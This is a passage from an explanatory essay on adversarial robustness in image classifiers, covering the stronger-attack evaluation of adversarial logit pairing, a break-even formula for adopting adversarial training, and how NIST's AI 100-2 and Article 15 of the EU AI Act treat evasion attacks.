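The robust accuracy reported for adversarial logit pairing (ALP) was a larger problem. Kannan and colleagues had tried attacks of at most ten steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the models that the ALP team had released. A targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the network give the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of the images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. ALP had made the loss surface around some images bumpier, so PGD needed more steps to find the harmful perturbations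 that still existed.

With robust accuracy of 0.6% for the defended network and zero for the undefended one, the break-even share of attacks rises from 7.1% to about 78%. If the defended network's robust accuracy is 0.1%, the share is about 95%. Hardly any system is attacked that often, so the conclusion reverses and the undefended network is almost always the better choice.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the ALP team told Engstrom and colleagues that its published results came from other, unreleased models. Another group reported in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) that ALP may provide some real robustness, but much less than its inventors had claimed.

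Current defences have held up better. The table below applies the formula to four networks at 4/255, using the clean accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured with and without adversarial training. The robust accuracies, measured under AutoAttack, come from Liu and colleagues for ResNet-50 and from the 1,000 images that Reznik and colleagues used for the others. Undefended networks score close to zero under this attack, so r₀ is set to 0. The last column compares each defended network with ConvNeXt-L, the most accurate undefended network in the table, because a defender can choose a different design.

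| Network | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Robust accuracy, defended | Break-even share, same design | Break-even share, against undefended ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | 34.1% | 22.3% | 34.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.3% | 70.4% | 42.2% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| ViT-B | 75.8% | 73.4% | 49.7% | 4.6% | 18.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 78.1% | 60.1% | 9.4% | 9.4% |

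The case for defense is strongest for ConvNeXt-L, where the benefit outweighs the lost ordinary accuracy if more than about one input in eleven is a perturbation attack. The 2018 figure was roughly the same, but the current one is based on much stronger attacks and on networks that keep three fifths of their answers. ViT-B's 4.6% is misleadingly low because the undefended version was not very accurate.

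These shares also depend on ordinary inputs being as easy to classify as ImageNet pictures. Adversarial training cut ConvNeXt-L's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 41.3% to 14.1%. If a tenth of ordinary inputs were as hard as ImageNet-A, adversarial training would lower average accuracy on unattacked inputs by about 8.3 points instead of 6.2, and the break-even share would rise to about 12%.

Two further assumptions matter more. The formula treats every attacker as someone who computes a perturbation within the budget, and it counts all errors as equally costly. Let s be the share of attacks that really are of this kind, and suppose that the other attackers keep looking until they find something that fools either model. Let c be the cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary error. The break-even share becomes:

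q = (a₀ − a₁) / ((a₀ − a₁) + c × s × (r₁ − r₀))

| Assumption for ConvNeXt-L | s | c | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attackers compute small perturbations | 1 | 1 | 9.4% |
| One attacker in ten does | 0.1 | 1 | 50.8% |
| All do, and a successful attack costs ten times as much | 1 | 10 | 1.0% |
| One in ten does, and a successful attack costs ten times as much | 0.1 | 10 | 9.4% |

If Apruzzese and colleagues are right about real attackers, s is small for most systems, and a defence against small perturbations is hard to justify unless successful attacks are very damaging. A filter for illegal pictures or an agent that can spend money might meet that condition, but a phone app that labels flowers almost certainly doesn't. For a car, q is tiny because nearly all the images come from ordinary roads, but c could be very large, so we can't use the formula to decide whether the defence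 is justified without estimates of both.

The formula also treats q as fixed, although publishing a weak model may attract attackers. The formula is most useful for showing how much the case for a defence depends on facts about attackers that no benchmark measures.

### How NIST and the EU AI Act treat the two kinds of failure

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), a taxonomy of deliberate attacks. For systems that classify or predict, it distinguishes evasion, where the attacker manipulates inputs to a trained model, from attacks on training data and on privacy. It describes evasion mainly in terms of test inputs whose label an attacker can change with a minimal perturbation, which is close to the narrow definition of an adversarial example. An unmodified photograph that fools a classifier does not fit that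 description well, even if an attacker selected it.

NIST covers ordinary errors in a separate document, its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. The framework places accuracy and robustness to new conditions under "valid and reliable" and resistance to attacks under "secure and resilient". A photograph that is hard to classify could therefore fall under either heading, depending on who submitted it and why.

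Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers, in high-risk AI systems, both accidental failures and failures caused by deliberate attacks. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Paragraph 5 concerns unauthorised people who try to exploit a system's weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

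This wording is close to Goodfellow's broad definition and sets no limit on the size of a change. It clearly covers a blurred logo on a phishing page. Whether it covers an existing photograph is less clear, because an attacker who selected the photograph did not design it, although a court or regulator might read "design" more loosely. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates mainly through its vehicle-approval laws.

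Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. It sets no perturbation budget or minimum accuracy, so a provider whose defence against perturbations lowers accuracy on ordinary images has to work out whether the trade-off is appropriate for that system. To do so, the provider needs some estimate of who will attack the system and how.
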